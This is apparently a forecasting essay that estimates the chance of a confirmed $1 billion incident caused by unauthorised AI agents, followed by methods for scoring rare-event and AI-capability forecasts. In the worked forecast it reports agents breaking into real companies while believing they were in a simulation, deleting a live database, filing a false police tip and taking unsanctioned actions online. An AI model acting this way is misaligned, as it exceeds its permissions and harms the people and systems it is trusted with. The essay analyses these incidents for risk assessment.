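One objection is that a figure such as 0.15% looks like a measurement but combines several guesses. Halstead and Righetti largely accept this, acknowledging that people may put too much weight on numbers and that a single figure can mislead when experts disagree deeply. Adding more steps to a model doesn't necessarily help, because each step requires another guess, which may be wrong in the same direction as the others.

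They answer that the alternative is usually intuition, which has the same biases but makes them harder to see. Two people who both call a risk "low" may differ by a factor of a hundred without knowing it. If they write down a number for each step, they can see whether they disagree about attackers' skill, attackers' motives or the strength of defences, and which experiment would help settle the disagreement. Active Site's trial, for example, directly tested one input to such an estimate.

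The estimates are most reliable for comparing scenarios that share the same uncertain baseline. In the institute's 2025 study, specialists put the yearly epidemic risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They put it at 0.4% if AI companies also had strong protection against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Even if the true risks were all several times higher or lower, it would still be useful to know that specialists expect these two measures to remove most of the increase in risk.

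Some decisions would also be the same even if the risk estimate were far too high. Righetti values the extra deaths in the AI scenario at about $100 billion a year. A safeguard that cost $100 million a year and removed half of that risk would be worth $50 billion a year if the estimate is right. If the estimate is a hundred times too high, the safeguard would still be worth $500 million a year, five times its cost. But if it cost $20 billion a year, an estimate three times too high would be enough to reverse the decision, and the present models are not accurate enough to settle that case.

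## A worked forecast from public information alone

A forecaster with no inside information starts on 5 December 2026 with this question:

> Before 31 December 2027, will a government or the company concerned publicly confirm an incident that involved AI agents acting without authorisation and caused at least $1 billion of damage?

The forecast is about 5% over 390 days (1.07 years), with a range of 2% to 10%. Some inputs are measured, meaning that someone counted or estimated them directly. Others are inferred, meaning that they are calculated from published figures. The rest are assumed, meaning that they are the forecaster's own judgement.

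### Deciding what counts

Manifold, a prediction site where people bet play money, has a similar question with unusually careful rules, *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* The forecaster can adopt its definition of an agent as an AI model set up so it can execute commands or code, but the other terms need more work.

**Without authorisation** means that the people running the agent had not permitted what it did, whatever the agent believed. Anthropic's models broke into real companies' systems after Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access. A case like that would count, because nobody had permitted attacks on real companies. A criminal's agents would not count if they did what the criminal wanted, which excludes cases like the one in Satter's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents* (2026), in which a hacker broke into websites belonging to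 more than 100 companies.

**Caused** means that the agent did the damage directly. Manifold excludes buggy code that an agent wrote and a person approved, which matters for the outages that hit American banks, airlines and email in November 2026. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, reports that a senator's office linked the banking outages to botched patches. AI had found flaws in the software faster than staff could safely fix them. AI was part of the cause, but the outages wouldn't count if people approved the patches.

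**Damage** means the total economic loss to everyone affected. If published estimates differ, the question resolves on their median. *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (Howard, 2026) gives that range for insured losses from Microsoft's November outage. An analysis by the consultancy Anderson Economic Group, summarised in CFi.CN's *研报警示：科技故障经济损失已超自然灾害* (2026), put the total loss at about $7 billion. A question that didn't specify which kind of loss to use could resolve either way on the same event.

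An incident is **confirmed** if the agent's action is named as the main cause in a published finding by a government body, or in a statement by the company that ran the agent or suffered the damage. The damage figure can come from someone else. An official's opinion is not enough. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Trump White House is starting to admit*, reports that during the November outages the US Homeland Security secretary said on television, "I believe that it's the SI", meaning superintelligence. Microsoft blamed an error in a network upgrade.

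Three people named in advance decide by majority and publish their reasons.

### How often failures this large happen

Tom Johansmeyer, who studies cyber insurance, counted 19 cyber catastrophes since 1998 that cost at least $1 billion in 2023 prices. He left out attacks on single companies, such as the one that cost the credit agency Equifax $1.4 billion, so the count is too low for this question. Many of his loss figures came from news sites and company blogs that didn't explain their methods.

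At least seven more events have reached the threshold since the start of 2023:

| Event | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| Theft of data through MOVEit, a file-transfer program, 2023 | $1 billion |
| Attack on Change Healthcare, a medical payments company, 2024 | About $2 billion |
| Attack on CDK, which supplies software to car dealers, 2024 | About $2 billion |
| Faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, 2024 | $1.7 billion |
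| Attack on Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | $2.5 billion |
| Microsoft outage, November 2026 | About $7 billion |
| Grounding of US flights, November 2026 | $1.9 billion |

The first four figures come from Johansmeyer's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*. Johansmeyer chose them over much higher estimates of $9 billion for MOVEit and $5.4 billion for CrowdStrike. The Jaguar Land Rover figure comes from Mastercard, and the last two come from Anderson Economic Group. CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) reports that Anderson ranked November as the second-costliest month of the century for such disruptions.

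Together that makes 26 events in 29 years, or 0.9 a year. Since the start of 2023 there have been seven in just over 3.9 years, or 1.8 a year. Johansmeyer thinks that catastrophes have become more frequent but smaller, which is a reason to lean towards the recent rate. But a list of seven is short, and two of the events came within days of each other. The forecaster uses 1.5 a year, so the chance of at least one event of any cause in the period is

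$$1 - e^{-1.5 \times 1.07} = 80\%$$

At 0.9 a year the chance would be 62%, and at 1.8 it would be 85%. The choice of 1.5 is an inference from the measured event counts.

### The share that agents might cause

None of the seven recent events is confirmed to have been caused by an agent's unauthorised action, but the true share could still be above zero. A common statistical correction adds half an event to both the confirmed and unconfirmed counts, which gives 0.5 out of 8, or 6%.

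Agents often overstep, but the known damage so far has been small. In a Salt Security survey, nearly half of security and technology professionals confirmed or suspected that an agent had taken unauthorised action in the past year. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports the survey and Anthropic's disclosure that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* describes a coding agent that moved about 1,446 units of a dollar-linked cryptocurrency between a user's accounts without permission; a billion dollars is almost 700,000 times that amount.

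A worse case shows how an agent could do serious damage without attacking anyone. An agent doing a routine task deleted the live database of the company PocketOS, causing an outage of more than 30 hours, according to IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026). The agent had more access than it needed, and the backups were fragile. Microsoft's outage was severe for only about 18 hours, so the damage depends far more on which customers rely on a system than on how long it is down. An agent would need similar access at a bank, an airline or a large cloud provider to cause a loss of $1 billion.

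The forecaster therefore halves the 6% and assumes a current share of 3%, with a plausible range of 1% to 10%. This input is weak because there is no record of large agent losses to measure it from.

### Better agents and unreleased models

The 3% describes today's agents, and the period runs for almost 13 months. At METR's estimate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the length of task that agents can complete would grow about twelvefold by the end. The risk probably won't grow that much. Longer tasks usually come with wider access, but agents may also make fewer careless mistakes, and companies will add controls. The forecaster assumes that the share grows with the square root of task length, so that it doubles every 7.2 months. Its average over the period, relative to today, is

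$$\frac{1}{12.8}\int_0^{12.8} 2^{t/7.2}\,dt \approx 2.0$$

where *t* is the number of months from now.

Unreleased models add a little more risk. If they are three months ahead of public ones, they can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long, which multiplies their risk by the square root of 1.8, or 1.34. The forecaster assumes that a third of the risk comes from such models, which gives an overall factor of 2/3 + 1.34/3, or about 1.1. A larger factor would count some of this risk twice, because several of the incidents that shaped the 3% already involved models in testing.

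### Whether confirmation comes in time

An incident late in 2027 might cost $1 billion and still leave the answer as "no", because confirmation could come too late. Gibson (2026) reports in *Google agents attack outside companies* that Google's agents broke into three outside companies in May 2026 and that Google confirmed it only in September. OpenAI confirmed its part in the attack on Hugging Face about a week after the agents' activity ended. A loss of $1 billion would attract far more attention than either case, but investigators would also have to show that an agent caused it. The forecaster assumes that confirmation would take four months.

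If incidents were spread evenly over the period, 69% would happen early enough for confirmation to arrive in time. Under the growth assumption above, more of them happen late, so the share falls to 55%.

Some incidents would never be confirmed. ICAEW, an accountants' professional body, notes that after an agent reportedly disrupted part of Amazon's cloud service for 13 hours, Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool. A company facing $1 billion in claims would have an even stronger motive to dispute the cause, but a government would almost certainly investigate. The forecaster assumes that a government or company eventually confirms 70% of such incidents.

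| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the period | 1.07 years | Measured |
| Billion-dollar events a year | 1.5 | Inferred |
| Share that unauthorised agents cause today | 3% | Assumed |
| Average growth in that share | 2.0 times | Inferred from a measured doubling time and an assumed square root |
| Allowance for unreleased models | 1.1 times | Assumed |
| Share that happens early enough | 55% | Inferred from an assumed delay |
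| Share that gets confirmation | 70% | Assumed |

Multiplying these gives an expected 0.041 confirmed incidents, and 1 − *e*<sup>−0.041</sup> is 4.0%.

### Updating on a published test

The UK AI Security Institute ran 122 cybersecurity challenges in which it deliberately gave agents internet access. KRDO reports that in 10 of the runs, agents took "autonomous, unsanctioned action on the live internet, targeting real people and organizations". That is 8% of the runs, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 14% if the runs were independent. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

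Such a result is somewhat more likely if agents are close to causing a disaster than if they are not. The forecaster assumes that a result at least this bad had a 65% chance if a confirmed billion-dollar incident is coming and a 50% chance if one isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 1.3. The odds of an incident rise from 0.041 to 0.054, and the probability from 4.0% to 5.1%.

A bigger update would be hard to justify because the test used hacking challenges, whereas most agents write code, answer customers or move data. The result was also not very surprising, since both OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed that their agents had broken into real systems. The results of the 10 runs were measured, but both probabilities in the ratio are assumptions.

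### A second estimate from a chain of conditions

The first estimate is based on ordinary outages and how many of them agents might cause. A second starts with agents that have already broken out and lists the conditions that would have to be met for one of them to do $1 billion of damage. Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have been met.

| Condition | Probability | Status |
|---|---|---|
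| Another AI company's agents attack or enter outside systems without permission | 97% | Inferred |
| In at least one such incident, agents gain control of a system that many businesses depend on | 40% | Assumed |
| They disrupt or damage it | 40% | Assumed |
| The loss reaches $1 billion | 30% | Assumed |
| A government or company eventually confirms the cause | 70% | Assumed |
| It does so before the deadline | 55% | Inferred from an assumed delay |

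The first figure is based on three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose agents did this in 2026. Three occurrences in about 11 months imply an expected 3.5 in the period, so the probability of at least one is 1 − *e*<sup>−3.5</sup>, or 97%. In this row, "another" means another occurrence, which could involve one of the same companies.

The 40% for reaching an important system is much less certain. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took full control of one of its servers, so they could already get into a technology company. Defenders may also be slow to react. Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the three companies Claude hacked hadn't noticed. SecurityWeek reports that the session in another Anthropic incident ended only when the model ran out of its computing budget. But the third condition gets only 40% because most of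 these agents were looking for information, and reading a database harms its owner far less than deleting it.

November's events help estimate the fourth condition. Grounding flights on a single day cost $1.9 billion, and Microsoft's outage cost several times that, so an agent that stopped a similarly important system could quickly cause more than $1 billion in losses. Few systems are that important, and most companies would recover in hours, so the forecaster assumes 30%.

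Multiplying the six probabilities gives 1.8%.

This chain's estimate is too low because it covers only agents that go outside the company running them. A bank's own agent could also delete the bank's records, as happened at PocketOS. The first estimate includes both routes. Both estimates use the same figures for confirmation and delay, so their agreement on those points adds no evidence.

### Combining the two

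The forecaster combines the estimates by taking the geometric average of their odds. For probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ with equal weight,

$$o = \sqrt{\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} \times \frac{p_2}{1-p_2}} \qquad\qquad p = \frac{o}{1+o}$$

The odds here are 0.054 and 0.018. Multiplying them and taking the square root gives 0.031, or a probability of 3.0%. A simple average of the probabilities would be 3.5%.

The choice of method matters more when estimates are further apart. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who put the same event at 1% and 10%. Averaging their odds geometrically gives 3.2%, while averaging their probabilities gives 5.5%. If only one expert is right and nobody can tell which, 5.5% is correct. The geometric average makes more sense when both are rough estimates of the same quantity and each could be too high or too low by some factor. That describes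 the two estimates here fairly well, since both multiply several uncertain inputs.

### Allowing for the model being wrong

The 3.0% is correct only if the structure of both estimates is roughly right, and it may not be. Thousands of copies of one agent could share a flaw and fail on the same day, which would make the past rate of outages a poor guide. Neither estimate includes the chance that a government finds that an agent caused an incident that has already happened. The judges might also interpret "without authorisation" more broadly than the forecaster expected.

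The forecaster puts a 10% probability on the model being badly wrong. In that case the chance of "yes" needs a separate estimate, and the forecaster assumes 20%, close to the 21% at which Manifold's question stood. That market was thinly traded and covered only 2026, so it is a rough guide and no more. The final estimate is

$$0.9 \times 3.0\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 4.7\%$$

This time the forecaster averages probabilities, because either the model is roughly right or it isn't.

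The allowance raises the answer by more than half and accounts for over 40% of the total. If the two methods had given only 0.03%, the allowance would have raised the final figure to 2.03%, almost 70 times as high. Adding safeguards to the model can't bring the answer below 2% unless the forecaster also becomes more confident in the model itself. People who report a catastrophe risk of one in a million are implicitly claiming that the chance of a serious mistake in their reasoning is tiny.

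### Which assumptions matter most

The table shows the final answer when one input changes and the rest stay the same.

| Input | Value used | Low and high values | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of "yes" if the model is badly wrong | 20% | 5% to 45% | 3.2% to 7.2% |
| Share of billion-dollar events that agents cause today | 3% | 1% to 10% | 3.6% to 7.0% |
| Chance that agents control an important system | 40% | 10% to 80% | 3.4% to 5.9% |
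| Chance that the model is badly wrong | 10% | 5% to 20% | 3.9% to 6.4% |
| Chance of eventual confirmation | 70% | 30% to 90% | 3.2% to 5.5% |
| Growth in risk with task length | Square root | None to fully proportional | 4.3% to 5.3% |
| Billion-dollar events a year | 1.5 | 0.9 to 1.8 | 4.1% to 5.0% |

The first two rows affect the answer most. The 45% is the chance that Manifold traders gave in 2025 of an incident by the end of 2027, on the broader question *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*. It is a generous upper value because the question also covers AI that isn't an agent and counts each death as $10 million of damage.

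Capability growth has surprisingly little effect on the forecast. Faster growth makes incidents more common, but it also moves more of them to the end of the period, too late to be confirmed in time. The forecast may also vary too little with growth, because the chain of conditions includes growth only through that delay. Over three years, the growth assumption would matter much more.

Setting both of the first two rows to their low values gives 2.1%, and setting them to their high values gives 9.5%. The forecaster therefore reports about 5%, with a range of 2% to 10%. Nobody knows how likely the extreme values are, so this isn't a 95% interval. The range is wide mainly because no agent has yet caused a confirmed loss close to $1 billion, so the forecaster has to guess how small failures relate to large ones. Better data on ordinary outages would barely narrow it.

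### What would change the forecast

Microsoft has not disclosed whether an AI agent acting without permission made the faulty change behind its November outage, and no other undisclosed fact could change the forecast more. Microsoft's explanation gives no particular reason to think one did. But if internal records showed that one did, the damage would already be far above $1 billion and only the confirmation would be missing, so the forecast might jump from 5% to 50%. It would hardly move if the records showed that a person made the change.

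Banks, airlines and cloud companies could count how often their agents have exceeded their permissions on live systems, and record how close each case came to causing a long outage. With those figures, a forecaster could replace the 3% with a measurement.

Several public developments in the next year should raise the forecast:

- **A confirmed loss above $100 million from an unauthorised agent.** This would show that agents can reach expensive systems. Raising their share from 3% to 10% would then be reasonable, which puts the answer at about 7%.
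- **Companies letting agents install patches without human approval.** Forlini reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to fix flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Companies under that much pressure may be tempted to remove the person who approves each change, and a faulty patch could then count.
- **A test of ordinary office or coding tasks in which agents overstep as often as they did in the institute's hacking challenges.** This would remove the main reason for making only a small update.

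Others should lower it:

- **A quiet first half of 2027.** With a four-month delay, an incident after August would be too late. If no likely incident has happened by the end of June, about 69% of the chance in the two estimates has gone, and their combined figure falls from 3.0% to about 1%. The allowance for model error should shrink too, though not by as much.
- **Hard limits on what agents can do.** IANS recommends keeping backups separate and restricting the actions with the largest possible impact. Evidence that large banks and cloud providers had done both would lower the chance that an agent's mistake becomes a long outage.
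- **Fewer large outages as companies work through their patches.** A security specialist whom Forlini interviewed expects the number of newly found flaws to peak and then decline. That would lower the base rate, although the sensitivity table shows that the effect on this forecast would be small.

Changes to insurance policies are harder to interpret. BNN Bloomberg's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reports that companies are trying to work out whether an autonomous AI system fits the usual definition of an attacker, and who is liable for what it does. An insurer that excludes agents may expect large losses, or may only want clearer wording. Published claims would be much better evidence because they would show the size as well as the frequency of losses caused by agents.

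## Checking forecasts of events that rarely happen

The question in the worked example, which was given a 5% forecast, will probably resolve as "no" at the end of 2027. That result would also be consistent with a forecast of 0.5% or 20%.

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with a scoring rule, which turns a probability and an outcome into a penalty. The two most common are

$$\text{Brier} = (p - o)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{Log} = -\,[\,o \ln p + (1-o)\ln(1-p)\,]$$

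where *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Under both rules, forecasters get the best score on average by stating the probability they actually believe.

| | Forecast of 0.1% | Forecast of 1% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, no event | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.000099 |
| Log score, no event | 0.00100 | 0.01005 | 0.00905 |
| Brier score, event | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.018 |
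| Log score, event | 6.9 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

If the event doesn't happen, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% get almost the same Brier score, even though the first is ten times the second. The scores differ by about 0.0001. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives average Brier scores of 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters, a gap about 200 times as large.

The Brier score also gives forecasters little reason to be careful with small probabilities. Someone who believes the risk is 1% but reports 0.1% expects to worsen their score by only 0.00008. If the disaster happens, a forecast of one in a million scores barely worse than one in a thousand. The log score is better here because it gives the one-in-a-million forecast a penalty of 13.8, twice the 6.9 for one in a thousand.

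### How many questions it would take

Suppose one forecaster gives every possible disaster on a long list a 0.1% chance, another gives each a 1% chance, and one of them is right. Each disaster that doesn't happen favours the lower forecast by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009 to 1. It would take about 330 questions in a row without a disaster to favour the lower forecast by 20 to 1.

A judge needs about 630 questions to have at most a 5% chance of picking the wrong forecaster, whichever one is right. At ten questions a year, that would take about 63 years. The judge would pick the forecaster who said 1% if at least three disasters happened, and the one who gave the lower probability if fewer did.

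The questions also have to be independent. Asking whether AI will cause a disastrous outage in each of 100 countries doesn't provide 100 tests if a single flaw could cause all the outages.

Even ordinary questions may not show which of two similarly skilled forecasters is better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from the forecasting site Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, but a gap at least that large would appear about 93% of the time if the teams were equally good.

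### Questions that settle sooner

A forecaster can break a rare disaster into steps, some of which are likely enough to test. The worked forecast, for example, included a 40% chance that agents would gain control of a system that many businesses depend on. About 20 independent questions of this kind would be enough to tell whether events given a 40% chance happen about 40% of the time or only 10%. But a good record on break-ins is little evidence of skill at forecasting the next step, which is whether an agent that gets in will cause $1 billion of damage.

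The best intermediate questions are ones on which the forecasters disagree. In March 2025, Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI", matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027. In November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt put the chance of this at about 6% in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* Greenblatt interpreted Anthropic's statement as a probability of roughly 50%, and proposed counting the prediction as false if AI clearly couldn't automate AI research, among other things, by the start of July 2027.

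If that happens, the result will favour Greenblatt over Anthropic by only 0.94/0.5, or less than 2 to 1. Greenblatt therefore worked out what should happen earlier if Anthropic was right. By June 2026, AI would make research engineers almost three times as fast and would usually succeed at tasks that take an employee two weeks. Greenblatt expected that by the end of the year AI would make them only about 1.75 times as fast and would manage tasks that take nearly a day. The post also set out in advance how much each outcome should change people's views.

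This is a good example for other forecasters to follow, but it has two weaknesses. Anthropic never endorsed the milestones, so it could disown them. The dispute over Anthropic's staff survey also showed that the speedup is hard to measure, so a milestone needs an agreed method of measurement as well as a number.

### Scoring conditional forecasts

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters what would follow from several hypothetical advances in automating AI research. Researchers can score each answer only if the advance it assumes happens. If ten questions depend on independent conditions that each have a 10% chance of coming true, there is a 35% chance that none of the questions can ever be scored.

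Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a policymaker. Severe harm might be more likely in years when companies delay releases, because they delay when they have found something dangerous. That wouldn't mean the delays cause harm. Alexander describes an attempt by the institute to study the difference between correlation and causation using Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, which nobody can do with the real world. The method could show whether a forecaster understands cause and effect in the game, but that skill may not carry over to AI risk.

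### Checking whether probabilities fit together

A judge can find some errors without waiting for any outcome. If *H* is the harm and *C* is a condition such as a model crossing a dangerous threshold, then

$$P(H) = P(C)\,P(H \mid C) + P(\text{not } C)\,P(H \mid \text{not } C)$$

Someone might put the chance of a disaster at 0.1%, the chance that a model crosses the threshold at 30%, and the chance of disaster if it does at 3%. The last two figures imply a risk of at least 0.9%, so at least one of the three must be wrong.

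The same kind of check raises doubts about a recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), in which panellists predicted METR's 80% time horizon. The horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace it would reach eight hours around September 2027, but the median expert's date for eight hours was 2030. Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours in 2028, which is much more consistent.

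The experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, and a group's medians needn't match any one person's views. A judge would still ask why progress should slow so much just after the end of the year. Forecasts can pass such a consistency check and still be wrong.

### Predicting the next disclosure

Outsiders can also forecast what a company or an evaluator will reveal. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) checked their model of AI progress this way in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that METR's estimates implied AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had assigned a probability below 4% to a speedup that large by November. If a rival model had assigned it 20%, the disclosure would have favoured the rival by at least 5 to 1, far more than a year without a disaster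 could.

The test is only as reliable as the disclosure, and METR's estimate was very uncertain, so some of the apparent miss may come from METR's own error. We learn less from asking forecasters to predict what other people will say. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel some questions of this kind, such as whether most members will one day agree that human-level AI exists. The institute revised its first report after a reader found an error involving such a question, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

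### The record on capabilities

Several groups have made dated forecasts of AI capabilities that others can now check. The largest recent set comes from a survey that 421 people answered around the start of 2025. Many of them were early in AI careers and expected rapid progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened. The table also includes a 2022 tournament, forecasts by Ajeya Cotra and by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the 2026 panel.

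| Forecast | Predicted | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (2022 tournament) | 2.3% from superforecasters, 8.6% from experts | It did, in July 2025 | Too slow |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by end of 2025 (survey) | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| Score on Cybench, a hacking test, by end of 2025 (survey) | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
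| Score on FrontierMath by end of 2025 (survey) | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 (survey) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| AI writes 90% of code (Amodei, 2025) | By September 2025 | About 80% at Anthropic in mid-2026 | Too fast |
| 50% time horizon, end of 2026 (Cotra, January 2026) | 24 hours | 27 hours in November | Small so far |
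| The same (Cotra, March 2026) | Over 100 hours | 27 hours in November | Probably too fast |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 (panel, spring 2026) | 3.4 to 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Almost certainly too slow |

Cotra's two forecasts show how hard it is to know when to revise a forecast. On 14 January, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. On 5 March, Cotra called the January forecast "much too conservative" and guessed more than 100 hours.

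Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours in November, which is close to the January median. Even the largest systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered, a factor of 2.3, would raise that figure only to about 62 hours. The comparison is imperfect because METR now uses harder tasks, and Cotra's second guess was about tasks like the old ones. Even so, the original forecast looks better now than it did seven weeks after Cotra made it.

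Greenblatt's 6% forecast can't be scored yet, but the trend cited to support it has already proved too slow. That trend pointed to time horizons of 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours at 80% success by the end of 2026, and Mythos Preview passed the 3-hour mark in May.

Most forecasting errors in the past 18 months were underestimates of AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts less. The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI wouldn't solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

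Company leaders predicted slightly faster progress than occurred. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months took 6 to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, was also too fast, as events moved at 70% to 90% of its pace. But it underestimated revenue, putting the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

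The boldest forecaster is not necessarily the most skilled. In the 2022 tournament, experts expected faster change than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which helped them on AI but hurt them on climate, where forecasters expected too much. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 settled questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

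Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

Several misses in the same direction may also come from a single mistake. Scores in coding, mathematics and hacking all rose with the same general improvement in models, so someone who misjudged its pace would have missed on all three. Todd's early forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and the faster one continued.

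The date on which a forecast is judged also matters. According to FutureSearch, which worked on the timeline forecast for *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind the scenario, pushed back his median date for AI that outperforms human coders to 2029 during 2025, partly because progress was slower than expected. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the median for a similar milestone moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues expected AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027. Someone judging *AI 2027* in January 2026 would have thought it much less accurate than someone judging it that November.

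### Does skill on capabilities carry over to disasters?

Skill at forecasting capabilities should carry over in part to forecasting severe risks. A forecaster who misjudges when a dangerous ability will arrive will also misjudge how long people will be exposed to it. Both kinds of forecasting also benefit from starting with past rates, revising in proportion to the evidence and admitting mistakes.

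In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risks were all close to zero. Individual accuracy scores were based on only 38 settled questions, so noise could hide a modest link. Still, the study doesn't support claims that the most accurate forecasters are more worried, or less worried, than others.

The 2025 survey supports the same conclusion. Participants predicted most benchmark scores well, but gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. Many had not expected models to meaningfully help people with basic training. In the laboratory trial described earlier, forecasters made the opposite mistake, expecting AI to help novices more than it did.

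A forecaster who gives every disaster a probability near zero will also have an excellent score until one happens. The "no change" rule did well in the tournament partly because many questions were about improbable events that didn't occur.

A forecaster's record of predicting capabilities is good evidence of how well they estimate one factor in the chain that leads to severe harm, but weak evidence about the rest. Suppose a forecast multiplies five estimates. The estimate of the model's ability is typically off by a factor of 5, and each of the other four by a factor of 3. If the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of about 15. A forecaster who cut the error on the model's ability to a factor of 2 would still typically be off by a factor of about 10.

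### Checks for judging someone else's tail forecast

- Ask for the probability over one year and over ten. A constant 1% a year implies almost 10% over a decade, so a forecaster who gives 2% for the decade should be able to explain why the risk will fall.
- Ask for the chance of the harm with and without one important condition, and the chance of the condition. Then see whether they combine to give the headline figure.
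- Ask how likely it is that the whole model is wrong, and what the risk would be in that case.
- Find all of the forecaster's settled predictions, including the ones they don't mention, and compare them with extending the trend and with assuming no change.
- Count how many separate causes lie behind those results. Ten benchmark forecasts that all depended on the pace of AI progress may be little better than one.
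- Ask what they expect the next risk report or incident investigation to show, and write down the probability before it comes out.
- Look at what they did after a miss. A forecaster who said beforehand how a result would change their mind, and then changed it by about that much, deserves more trust than one who explained the result away.
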